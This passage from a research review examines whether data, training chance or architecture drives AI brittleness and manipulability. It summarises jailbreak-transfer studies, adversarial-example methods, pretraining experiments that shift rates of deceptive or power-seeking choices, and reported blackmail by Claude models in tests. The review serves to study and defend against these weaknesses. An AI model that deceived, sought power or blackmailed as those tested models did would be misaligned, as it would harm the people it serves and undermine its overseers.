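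The negative documents had a surprisingly small effect at first, raising the rate by six points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them had a lower rate than the ordinary model (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to pretraining.

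Timing complicates this explanation. When Tice and colleagues added negative documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 67% or 74%, depending on how late they added them. After post-training it was still about 42%, worse than the ordinary model's. Yet the model with negative documents throughout was trained on all the same text as the 67% model, plus ten times as much negative text earlier in pretraining. The researchers have no clear explanation. They had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so chance may account for some of these differences.

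The positive documents had a much larger effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. But those questions also came from writing about AI safety, and the same language model wrote them in the same format. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity between the documents and the test may be the main reason for the effect. When they used fiction instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the effect was far weaker. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because they showed an AI's reasoning in more detail or because its models were more capable.

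Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of tendencies and say their models weren't capable enough for a more realistic test.

Even so, the results give some independent support to the idea that models fall back on pretraining in situations that later training doesn't cover. The safety examples used in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. The effects of pretraining lasted through this post-training, but post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have erased more of them.

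### Harmful text or missing good text

Adding positive documents helped far more than filtering. On the main questions, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training and 6 points after it, while positive documents lowered it by 36 and 25 points. With both, the rate was 4% before post-training and 7% after it, only slightly better than with positive documents alone. A member of the team said in a reply to Lermen's essay that this was why they did not make filtering a central recommendation.

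The comparison is not entirely fair to filtering, because the positive documents showed an AI making the right choice in the same situations that the test described, whereas the filter was a broad list of keywords. The results show that good examples can outweigh bad ones, but the late negative documents still did considerable harm, which post-training did not fully repair.

Adding good text and better post-training examples reduced blackmail in Claude models, but nobody has reported training a Claude model without the stories about evil AI. The evidence therefore favours supplying the missing good text as a fix, but it doesn't show how much the bad text contributed to the problem.

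Filtering would be difficult. Lermen weakly favours removing stories about psychotic AIs, but points out that a model could still learn about the powerful overpowering the weak from ordinary history. Adding positive documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

A model trained on ordinary web text doesn't always do badly on these tests. Olmo 3, a model of similar size whose developers relied heavily on filtered web text, chose the bad action 13% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model given the same prompt. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, chose it 8% of the time. The Olmo models differ from the ordinary one in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show why they did better. But they did about as well as the model trained on the positive documents that Tice and colleagues wrote, without using those documents.

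## How much models differ when trained again on the same data

Most of the experiments described so far trained only one or a few models on each dataset, so some of the effects of cleaner or dirtier data could be due to chance. Researchers can check this by training several models on the same data and comparing how they fail.

### Underspecification

Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, and chance determines which one a training run produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. They contrast it with failures caused by a misleading pattern in the data. For example, one skin lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.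 Any model that fits such data well should rely on the same marks. If a failure comes from underspecification, models retrained on the same data should fail in different ways.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies correctly classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

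Chance affected how accurate each copy was, but pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Most of that drop must come from something all the copies shared, such as their data, architecture or objective.

Underspecification also overlaps with narrow coverage. D'Amour and colleagues argue that training data often contains too little information to separate a sensible solution from a fragile one. Adding pixelated pictures to the training set would presumably rule out many fragile solutions. In such cases, a gap in the data makes weaknesses possible, and chance determines which ones a model has.

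Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained ten times on the same text at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar from run to run. But on individual questions, agreement between two runs of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

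### Which jailbreaks work on which models

None of those language models had learned to refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test whether retraining changes which jailbreaks work. It started with models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well small experiments predict the best data for larger models. These included three models for each of 25 data recipes, all with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The three models for each recipe differed only in the pretraining seed.

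Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They ran it twice from each model, with a different seed for the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and any coherent response that wasn't a refusal counted as a successful attack.

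This gave each model a success rate for every prompt. The researchers measured how well two models agreed by the correlation between their rates, which is 1 if the prompts that work best on one model also work best on the other in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no such relationship. With only 20 responses per prompt, random noise would keep even two identical models below 1, so they corrected for it:

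corrected correlation = r ÷ √(ρₐ × ρᵦ)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρₐ and ρᵦ are the two models' reliabilities, or how closely each model's rates would match those from a fresh set of its own responses. In one group of models, a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945 gave a corrected correlation of 0.984. The table shows the averages for the whole study.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
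|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, from 0.984 to 0.811. Changing the recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032, to 0.779. The first drop was about 5.4 times as large as the second, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.2. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation for all 25 recipes.

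This means that some test results hold only for one training run. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, each of which can be used with many different requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs that used the same recipe.

Jailbreaks transfer fairly well between models. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, those prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe, and 8% less often on a model with a different recipe. Most models refuse the crudest requests and give in to the strongest templates, which keeps all the correlations between models high. For the prompts built from templates, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only how well particular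 combinations worked. The correlation was then 0.946 between models from the same run, 0.421 between models that shared only a recipe, and 0.365 between models that shared neither. Chance in training therefore has a large effect on which particular combinations work, but much less on whether a generally strong attack works.

The judge made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as successes. This could have exaggerated the result, because models from the same run often give nearly identical responses and the judge would repeat its mistakes on them. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. On these responses, the uncorrected correlation was higher for models that shared a run, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The human figure has a wide interval (0.036 to 0.294), but it supports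 the direction of the result.

### Training again from the same seed

Reusing a model's seed doesn't always reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues tried this twice with one model, using the same data, starting weights and data order. The weights began to diverge at the first step, probably because training chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other. With the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models trained with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. A developer who retrains a model would need to test it again for jailbreaks, even if the recipe and seed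 are identical.

### How often a model fails

The data recipe matters much more for how often jailbreaks work overall. The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall success rate. If one recipe made every jailbreak succeed 10 percentage points more often, the pattern across prompts would stay the same. Two models can also each fail on half the prompts without failing on the same half.

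To compare the influences on the overall rate, Chang and colleagues divided up its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variances from independent sources add up, so each source has a share of the total. The calculation works like this with the judge's uncorrected figures:

| Source of difference | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
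| Data recipe | 3.5 | 12.25 | 51% |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 7.29 | 30% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 4.41 | 18% |

Corrected for the judge's mistakes, the shares were 49% for the recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% for the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% for the post-training seed (11% to 37%). These intervals are very wide, and with a different judge the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. Chang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the recipe matters more than the run. The safer conclusion is that both have a substantial effect.

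The 49% share describes only the differences between models, which were modest. It does not mean that data causes half of all successful jailbreaks. With the correction, jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, and the recipes' averages ranged from 24.6% to 34.7%. Every recipe produced models that people could jailbreak fairly often, and whatever caused that shared weakness adds nothing to the variance.

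Stricter filtering had no consistent effect on the rate. Keeping only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational raised it from 25.7% to 34.7%, the highest of any recipe. Keeping the top 10% of another dataset, as ranked by a different classifier, lowered it from 28.9% to 24.6%, the lowest of any recipe. This fits the mixed results of the filtering experiments and suggests that what a filter selects matters more than how much it removes.

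Comparing only a few models can easily mislead. When the researchers picked one model from each of two recipes, the recipe with the higher average attack success rate looked safer 23% of the time. Two models trained separately on the same recipe would typically differ by about 5 percentage points on the judge's scale. That is as large as the rise in attack success that Maini and colleagues found when they kept only the safest documents, although they used larger models and a different test.

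### Data against chance

Most of the 25 recipes are filtered versions of Common Crawl or mixtures that contain a lot of it, and some add code, mathematics or Reddit posts. All of them contain web text, so the study can't show how a model would behave without it. Data might well have accounted for a larger share of the differences between models if the recipes had been more varied. For the unusual recipe that kept only 3% of documents, changing the recipe lowered the correlation by 0.146, nearly as much as a new pretraining run did (0.179).

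All 150 models had the same architecture and training objective, so neither could account for any of the differences between them. The study therefore compares the effects of data and chance with each other, but not with those of architecture or objective. That would take experiments such as the comparisons of image models that vary the loss function, the error that training reduces.

The models are also tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run had a similar effect in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but three small sizes are a poor basis for predicting how the largest models behave. Repeated runs at larger sizes are rare because they are expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each took about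 15,000 hours of processor time to train.

### Data from the later stages of training

Changing the safety examples used in post-training had a larger effect than retraining. Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 of them, about 13% of the instruction examples, with the same number from other public sources. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety examples had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate runs with the same examples. The replacement also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks for the main recipe from 49% to 25%, as scored by the judge.

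Nearly all the drop in agreement came from prompts in one collection, WildJailbreak. The original safety examples included training prompts from that collection, so the models had probably learned something specific to its style. This is good evidence that data can matter more than chance differences between training runs, but it comes from examples chosen to teach refusal, not from scraped web text.

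Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that the last part of pretraining can matter too. They made six versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind, such as web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then trained all six versions on the same instructions, including examples of refusal.

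At that point, the versions were within about one percentage point of each other on tests of refusal, ability and following instructions. Further training on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the version that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text. The other four got little or no protection. Because all six came from one partly trained model, luck in that earlier training can't explain the difference.

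The safety text gave no such protection when the researchers placed it earlier in pretraining instead of at the end. The effect also nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens were very few compared with the model's earlier training. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need far more safety text to get the same benefit.

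## Data, architecture and loss function in image models

Researchers have varied the training data, architecture and loss function of image models separately. Most of their experiments test models under distribution shift, where the test images differ from the training images, so the results are more informative about brittleness than about manipulability.

### A lower score on the same kind of photograph

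In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, and removed wrong labels themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, though a reliable classifier should score about the same on both. The best classifier dropped from 83% to 72%.

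With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for only about one point of the difference between scores on the old and new tests. The results also count against the suspicion that researchers had used the old test for so long that their designs suited its particular images. Had that happened, gains on the old test should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

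Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. The result depended on how they selected images. When they kept the photographs that the most workers had picked, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. But how often workers picked an image doesn't explain the drop, because the rates were similar for the harder set (73%) and the original (71%). In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, people did about equally well on the old images and on the new ones that models found hardest. The classifiers had learned from a dataset that people had checked by hand, and they still lost accuracy because of a difference that nobody could describe.

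### Effective robustness

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a high score on unfamiliar images may only reflect general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test score

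The prediction comes from a line fitted to standard classifiers trained on ImageNet. For their new test set, Recht and colleagues found this line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 75% on the original test should therefore score about 63% on the new one (1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63.05). Its effective robustness is about 6 points if it scores 69% on the new test. At 63% it is zero, even if the classifier outscores many weaker ones.

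Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Newer architectures were more accurate, but their accuracy on new photographs was mostly no higher than their accuracy on the standard test predicted. Training methods designed for robustness often helped with artificial changes such as noise and blur, but this improvement was a poor predictor of how a model would handle new photographs. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness to new photographs was only 0.24.

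Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. On the test set from Recht and colleagues, the best models gained one or two points. One network trained on 300 million images, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million, gained nothing. Quantity alone doesn't seem to matter much here, since randomly discarding up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

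Chance in training probably has little effect on this measure. Ordinary accuracy predicted almost all the variation between standard models on the new test set, so a model's random seed is unlikely to explain a score well above the trend line.

### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to score far above the line. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on the new ImageNet test, compared with 12 for most ImageNet classifiers.

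CLIP differed from those classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its contents, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function. They ruled out size by citing the earlier result on discarding images at random, and ran no new experiments on it.

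To test whether training on language makes image models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on this text with CLIP's method and another on the usual labels, using the same images and the same type of image network. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting the text-trained model with the already trained language component of OpenAI's CLIP raised its ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to as much as 38.3%, but did not improve its effective robustness.

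Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset that did produce robust models. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. They fine-tuned a network trained on the images alone, using labels they made by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. Only 11% of the images received a label. The resulting classifier averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

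To test the effect of language at test time, the researchers ran more than a hundred experiments with different phrases, some padded with random words. The phrasing often changed CLIP's accuracy, but any apparent gain in effective robustness was no larger than they could get by mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses.

CLIP's loss function is contrastive, meaning it rewards the network for representing the two items in a matching pair similarly and those in other pairs differently. Models pretrained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. The masked autoencoder, which isn't contrastive, did somewhat better for reasons Fang and colleagues could not explain, but it remained far less robust than CLIP.

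The remaining possible cause, the contents of the training set, had a clear effect. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, whether or not they were trained with language. Fang and colleagues concluded that a more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

The comparisons that hold the images fixed are very good evidence that language is not the direct cause. The case for diversity is less direct, because Fang and colleagues did not measure diversity or vary it by degrees. Their models were also much less accurate than OpenAI's, so the argument depends on the same trends continuing at higher accuracy. But later work supports the main finding. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on any of several large web datasets were robust with every architecture tested, while those trained on the captioned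 ImageNet images were not.

### Scraped and curated images

ImageNet also came from the web, largely from Flickr, the source of YFCC. The main difference is how people chose the images. For ImageNet, workers checked that each photograph showed the intended object and were instructed to leave out drawings and paintings. YFCC-15M kept whatever users had uploaded, as long as it had an English title or description.

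This result counts against blaming web scraping for brittleness, because the dataset with less human checking produced the less brittle models. Data can still be the main cause of a difference in brittleness when web scraping is not the fault. ImageNet had fewer errors than the other dataset but narrower coverage, partly because of its curation.

Curation can make image models more robust, but it doesn't always. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that none was best on every test. Models trained on stock photographs from Shutterstock did best on sketches, and models trained on pictures from Reddit did best on objects shown in unusual positions and places. Carefully curated images from Wikipedia did not necessarily beat lightly filtered ones. The paper also cites a case where filtering helped. Developers used an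 existing CLIP model to filter Common Crawl, and new models trained on the result were more robust to some shifts.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of YFCC and LAION, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, effective robustness was between the levels that the two sources gave separately, even when they doubled the total to 30 million images. Mixing the sources did not combine their strengths, so "more diverse" data can't simply mean data from more websites.

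### Learning from images like those in the test

CLIP might have done well on unusual images because its training set already contained similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this with sketches of ImageNet objects. They started with about 200 million web images, plus ImageNet's training set, and removed the 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary images should score about 14% on the sketches, so the model still had roughly 31 points of effective robustness.

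Near-copies of the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's success. But removing a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and horses in the training set, and a model could learn from those how sketches depict objects. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to pick out 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images of different kinds.

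| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other art |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and other art | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings disappeared when it was trained without any. The researchers describe web-scale training as creating an illusion of generalisation, because styles that are assumed to be unfamiliar to the model were in its training data. This may not matter to someone who only wants a model that works on drawings, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a model will perform on kinds of images that the web lacks.

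The model trained only on photographs kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on shifted tests made of photographs. Some of the benefit of web data must therefore come from something other than drawings, perhaps the greater variety of its photographs.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mixture of styles more closely and also found that diversity was essential. Surprisingly, a model trained on a poorly chosen set of examples in a style could do worse on new objects in that style than a model trained without that style. Adding a few examples of a missing kind of image may therefore not be enough for a model to handle that kind well.

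### Architecture and the choice of measure

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) agree with Fang and colleagues about the loss function but disagree about architecture. They built JANuS, a dataset in which every image has a caption and a label, and tested models on 100 ImageNet categories. When they held the data fixed, CLIP's loss never gave an advantage over the ordinary classification loss. An ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate under distribution shift as a CLIP model with a similar image network trained on 400 million.

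Three of their models make it possible to compare data with architecture. Each learned from roughly 1.2 million images.

| Architecture and training data | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), JANuS | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Small vision transformer, JANuS | 82.3% | 46.4% |

Training the ResNet on ImageNet instead of JANuS lowered its accuracy under shift by 15 points, even though its ordinary accuracy rose. This looks like a real loss of robustness, although JANuS has an advantage because all its images belong to the 100 tested categories. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer of similar size lowered accuracy under shift by 19 points, but ordinary accuracy fell too, so part of the drop is due to the transformer being a weaker model overall.

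Feuer and colleagues mostly report average accuracy under shift instead of effective robustness, which partly explains why architecture looks more important in their results. They also argue that the old line no longer fits some newer networks. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the older VGG-16 scored 25% on sketches and the newer VOLO scored 55%. Architecture clearly affects how often a model is right, wherever the model falls relative to the line.

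Effective robustness can be a biased measure when ImageNet is the reference test. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the reference test resembles the training data and the shifted test does not, while for a model trained on other data, both tests differ from the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that accuracy on several reference tests, covering the training data of all the models compared, usually predicts accuracy under shift better than accuracy on ImageNet alone. Some of CLIP's apparent advantage could therefore come from the choice of reference test. This would not explain the drop from 39.6% to 17.8% on drawings, which comes from a direct comparison between two CLIP models.

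### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on unfamiliar images because it has learned a shortcut, a cue that usually gives the right answer in training but has no necessary connection with the object. The skin lesion classifier had learned a shortcut when it relied on surgeons' ink marks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) discusses the problem.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 97% to 23%. CLIP fell from 85% to 31%, and an ordinary classifier with the same type of transformer as CLIP fell from 77% to 46%. Web data evidently didn't protect CLIP in this case, but one category chosen as an illustration is weak evidence about the average across categories.

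Shortcuts are hard to assign to a single cause. Even if every turtle photograph is genuine and correctly labelled, a model can learn to rely on the background, because the photographs show turtles in their usual surroundings and the objective rewards any cue that improves the model's answers. More varied backgrounds would make this shortcut less useful, and a different objective might too.

Some errors blamed on backgrounds may also have other causes. CLIP models do worse on photographs of animals in unusual settings, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remained after the researchers replaced the background with grey and cropped the image around the animal. The animals in those photographs may themselves be harder to recognise. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes only a small share of errors to the background and warns that a fall in accuracy doesn't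 prove that a model was using the background.

Learning from captions seems to exchange some weaknesses for others. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than simple classifiers did, but was much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside an image. Writing in web images often names what the picture shows, so reading it helps a model match images to captions. Anyone can exploit this by sticking a handwritten label on an object, so it also makes the model easier to manipulate.

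### Current vision-language models

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about images, and many build on CLIP. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 40 open models of this kind for shortcuts. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited photograph. The extra errors on the erased object, compared with the control, measure how much the model relies on the scene.

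Ordinary test scores were a poor guide to this weakness. Across 18 of the models, how often a model made errors on randomly chosen objects was almost unrelated to how often it reported absent objects that the scene suggested (a rank correlation of −0.15). A similar measure, based on adding misleading words to images, predicted which models real handwritten stickers would fool, with a correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design it. Mohammad and Younis show which models rely on such cues but cannot explain why, because the models differ in data, architecture and training.

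Models that control robots from camera images and written instructions can be very brittle. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that small changes, especially to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position, could sharply reduce their success. Changing the instructions did less damage than expected, apparently because the models paid little attention to them. Models can therefore seem robust to rewording because they ignore the words. The researchers attribute differences in robustness to architecture and training method, but they also found that models trained on more varied data did better. They compared existing models, so they could not fully separate these causes.

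*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which two robot-control models were trained on the same artificially varied images. One had the usual objective of copying demonstrated actions. The other used a new method that aims to predict what comes next in a form that doesn't depend on the scene's appearance. Both succeeded on about 82% of the original tasks. When the scene's appearance changed, success fell to 38.2% with the usual objective and 69.1% with the new method.

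This is strong evidence that the training method can matter a great deal even when the data is the same. It doesn't necessarily contradict the results on CLIP, because the changes to the scene were artificial. Special training methods had also helped ImageNet classifiers handle artificial changes, but most of those gains did not carry over to new photographs.

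## Why small deliberate changes fool image classifiers

The image models in the previous section lost accuracy on photographs that happened to differ from their training data, but people can also make a model fail on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the change is usually too faint to notice, yet a classifier that recognised the original may confidently name something else. Such a classifier is brittle, because the change should not affect its answer, and easy to manipulate, because an attacker can often choose which wrong answer it gives.

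Attackers usually find the change with the same kind of calculation that trains a network. Training works out how each weight affects the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker with a copy of the model works out how each pixel affects the error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. A common limit is 8/255, which means no colour value may differ from the original by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

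Even classifiers trained on hand-checked data have this weakness, and so do networks trained on artificial data with no errors. Wrong or harmful web content therefore can't be the basic cause, though researchers still disagree about what the cause is.

### A fragile classifier from faultless data

An invented dataset makes the problem easy to calculate. It is adapted from an example by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each item belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has two kinds of feature:

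- One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features is an independent random number with a variance of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign is right only about 51% of the time. But when a classifier averages all 10,000, most of the randomness cancels:

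standard deviation of the average = 1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01

The average is still 0.03 in the right direction, which is now three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Each feature naturally varies by about 1 from item to item, so the shift is hard to spot in any single feature. But it moves the average of these features from 0.03 to −0.03, which is three of the average's own standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

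| The classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The attack works because all the shifts are in the same direction. Shifts of the same size in random directions would move the average by only about 0.0006, and accuracy would hardly change. This is why a classifier can stay accurate under random noise and still fail under a much fainter deliberate change.

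Using both kinds of feature barely helps against the attack. On the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the strong feature adds about 2.9 and the weak features together typically add about 18. After the attack, the weak features count for about 18 in the wrong direction, and the strong feature is too small to offset that.

Every label in this dataset is correct and the weak features do indicate the class, so cleaning the data or collecting more of it would not help. The classifier is fragile because the data contains many weak features and the objective rewards it for using them.

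### Patterns that people can't see

An invented example can only show that such a failure is possible. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same thing in real photographs. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With y as the correct label, +1 or −1, and δ as a change that the attacker may make, they define two properties:

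- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when the attacker chooses the worst δ for each image, so that the quantity averaged is the lowest possible y × f(x + δ).

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Each weak feature in the invented dataset is non-robust, because an attack changes its average from 0.03 to −0.03.

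To test whether photographs contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which all the labels looked wrong to a person. They might change a picture of a dog slightly so that an existing classifier identified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. They ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

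| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the faint changes had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It scored far higher, so the patterns that made the first classifier label a dog as a cat must also appear in ordinary pictures of cats.

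The last row of the table suggests that traces of visible cat added by the attack are unlikely to be the main explanation. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes should call ordinary dogs cats. The classifier still learned enough from the faint patterns to reach 43.7% accuracy.

A human auditor would have rejected every image in this dataset, yet a classifier trained on it was fairly good. A network can depend on features quite different from those a person would check.

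In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a classifier that was already robust. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. They concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset.

This explanation places the cause in the data, but not in the web's errors and abuse. The fragile features are in genuine photographs with correct labels, so filtering out false or harmful content wouldn't remove them. To remove them, the researchers had to use a classifier already made robust by a change to its training objective.

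### Flaws of a single model

Attackers can often fool a model they cannot access by building an adversarial example on another model. Shared features would explain this, because networks trained on similar images should learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained five architectures on altered images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

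Some adversarial examples fool only the model they were made for. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular set of weights. To identify them, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked classifier with different random seeds and compared the copies' average answer for the original image with their average answer for the altered one. If the answer changed about as much as it would between two real images of different classes, the attack had probably exploited a pattern in the data. If it barely changed, the flaw was specific to the attacked model.

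When the attacker could make only very faint changes, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs. With larger changes, most exploited patterns in the data. Bugs were also easy to undo. The researchers altered images to fool one model but not its copies, then applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked model returned to the right answer for 85.7% of these images. For ordinary adversarial examples, it kept the attacker's answer 95.1% of the time.

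Chance in training therefore seems to explain some adversarial examples, but not those that fool every copy. Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to fall between these two kinds. Their method assumes that copies trained with different seeds learn nearly the same features, which may not hold for every architecture or dataset.

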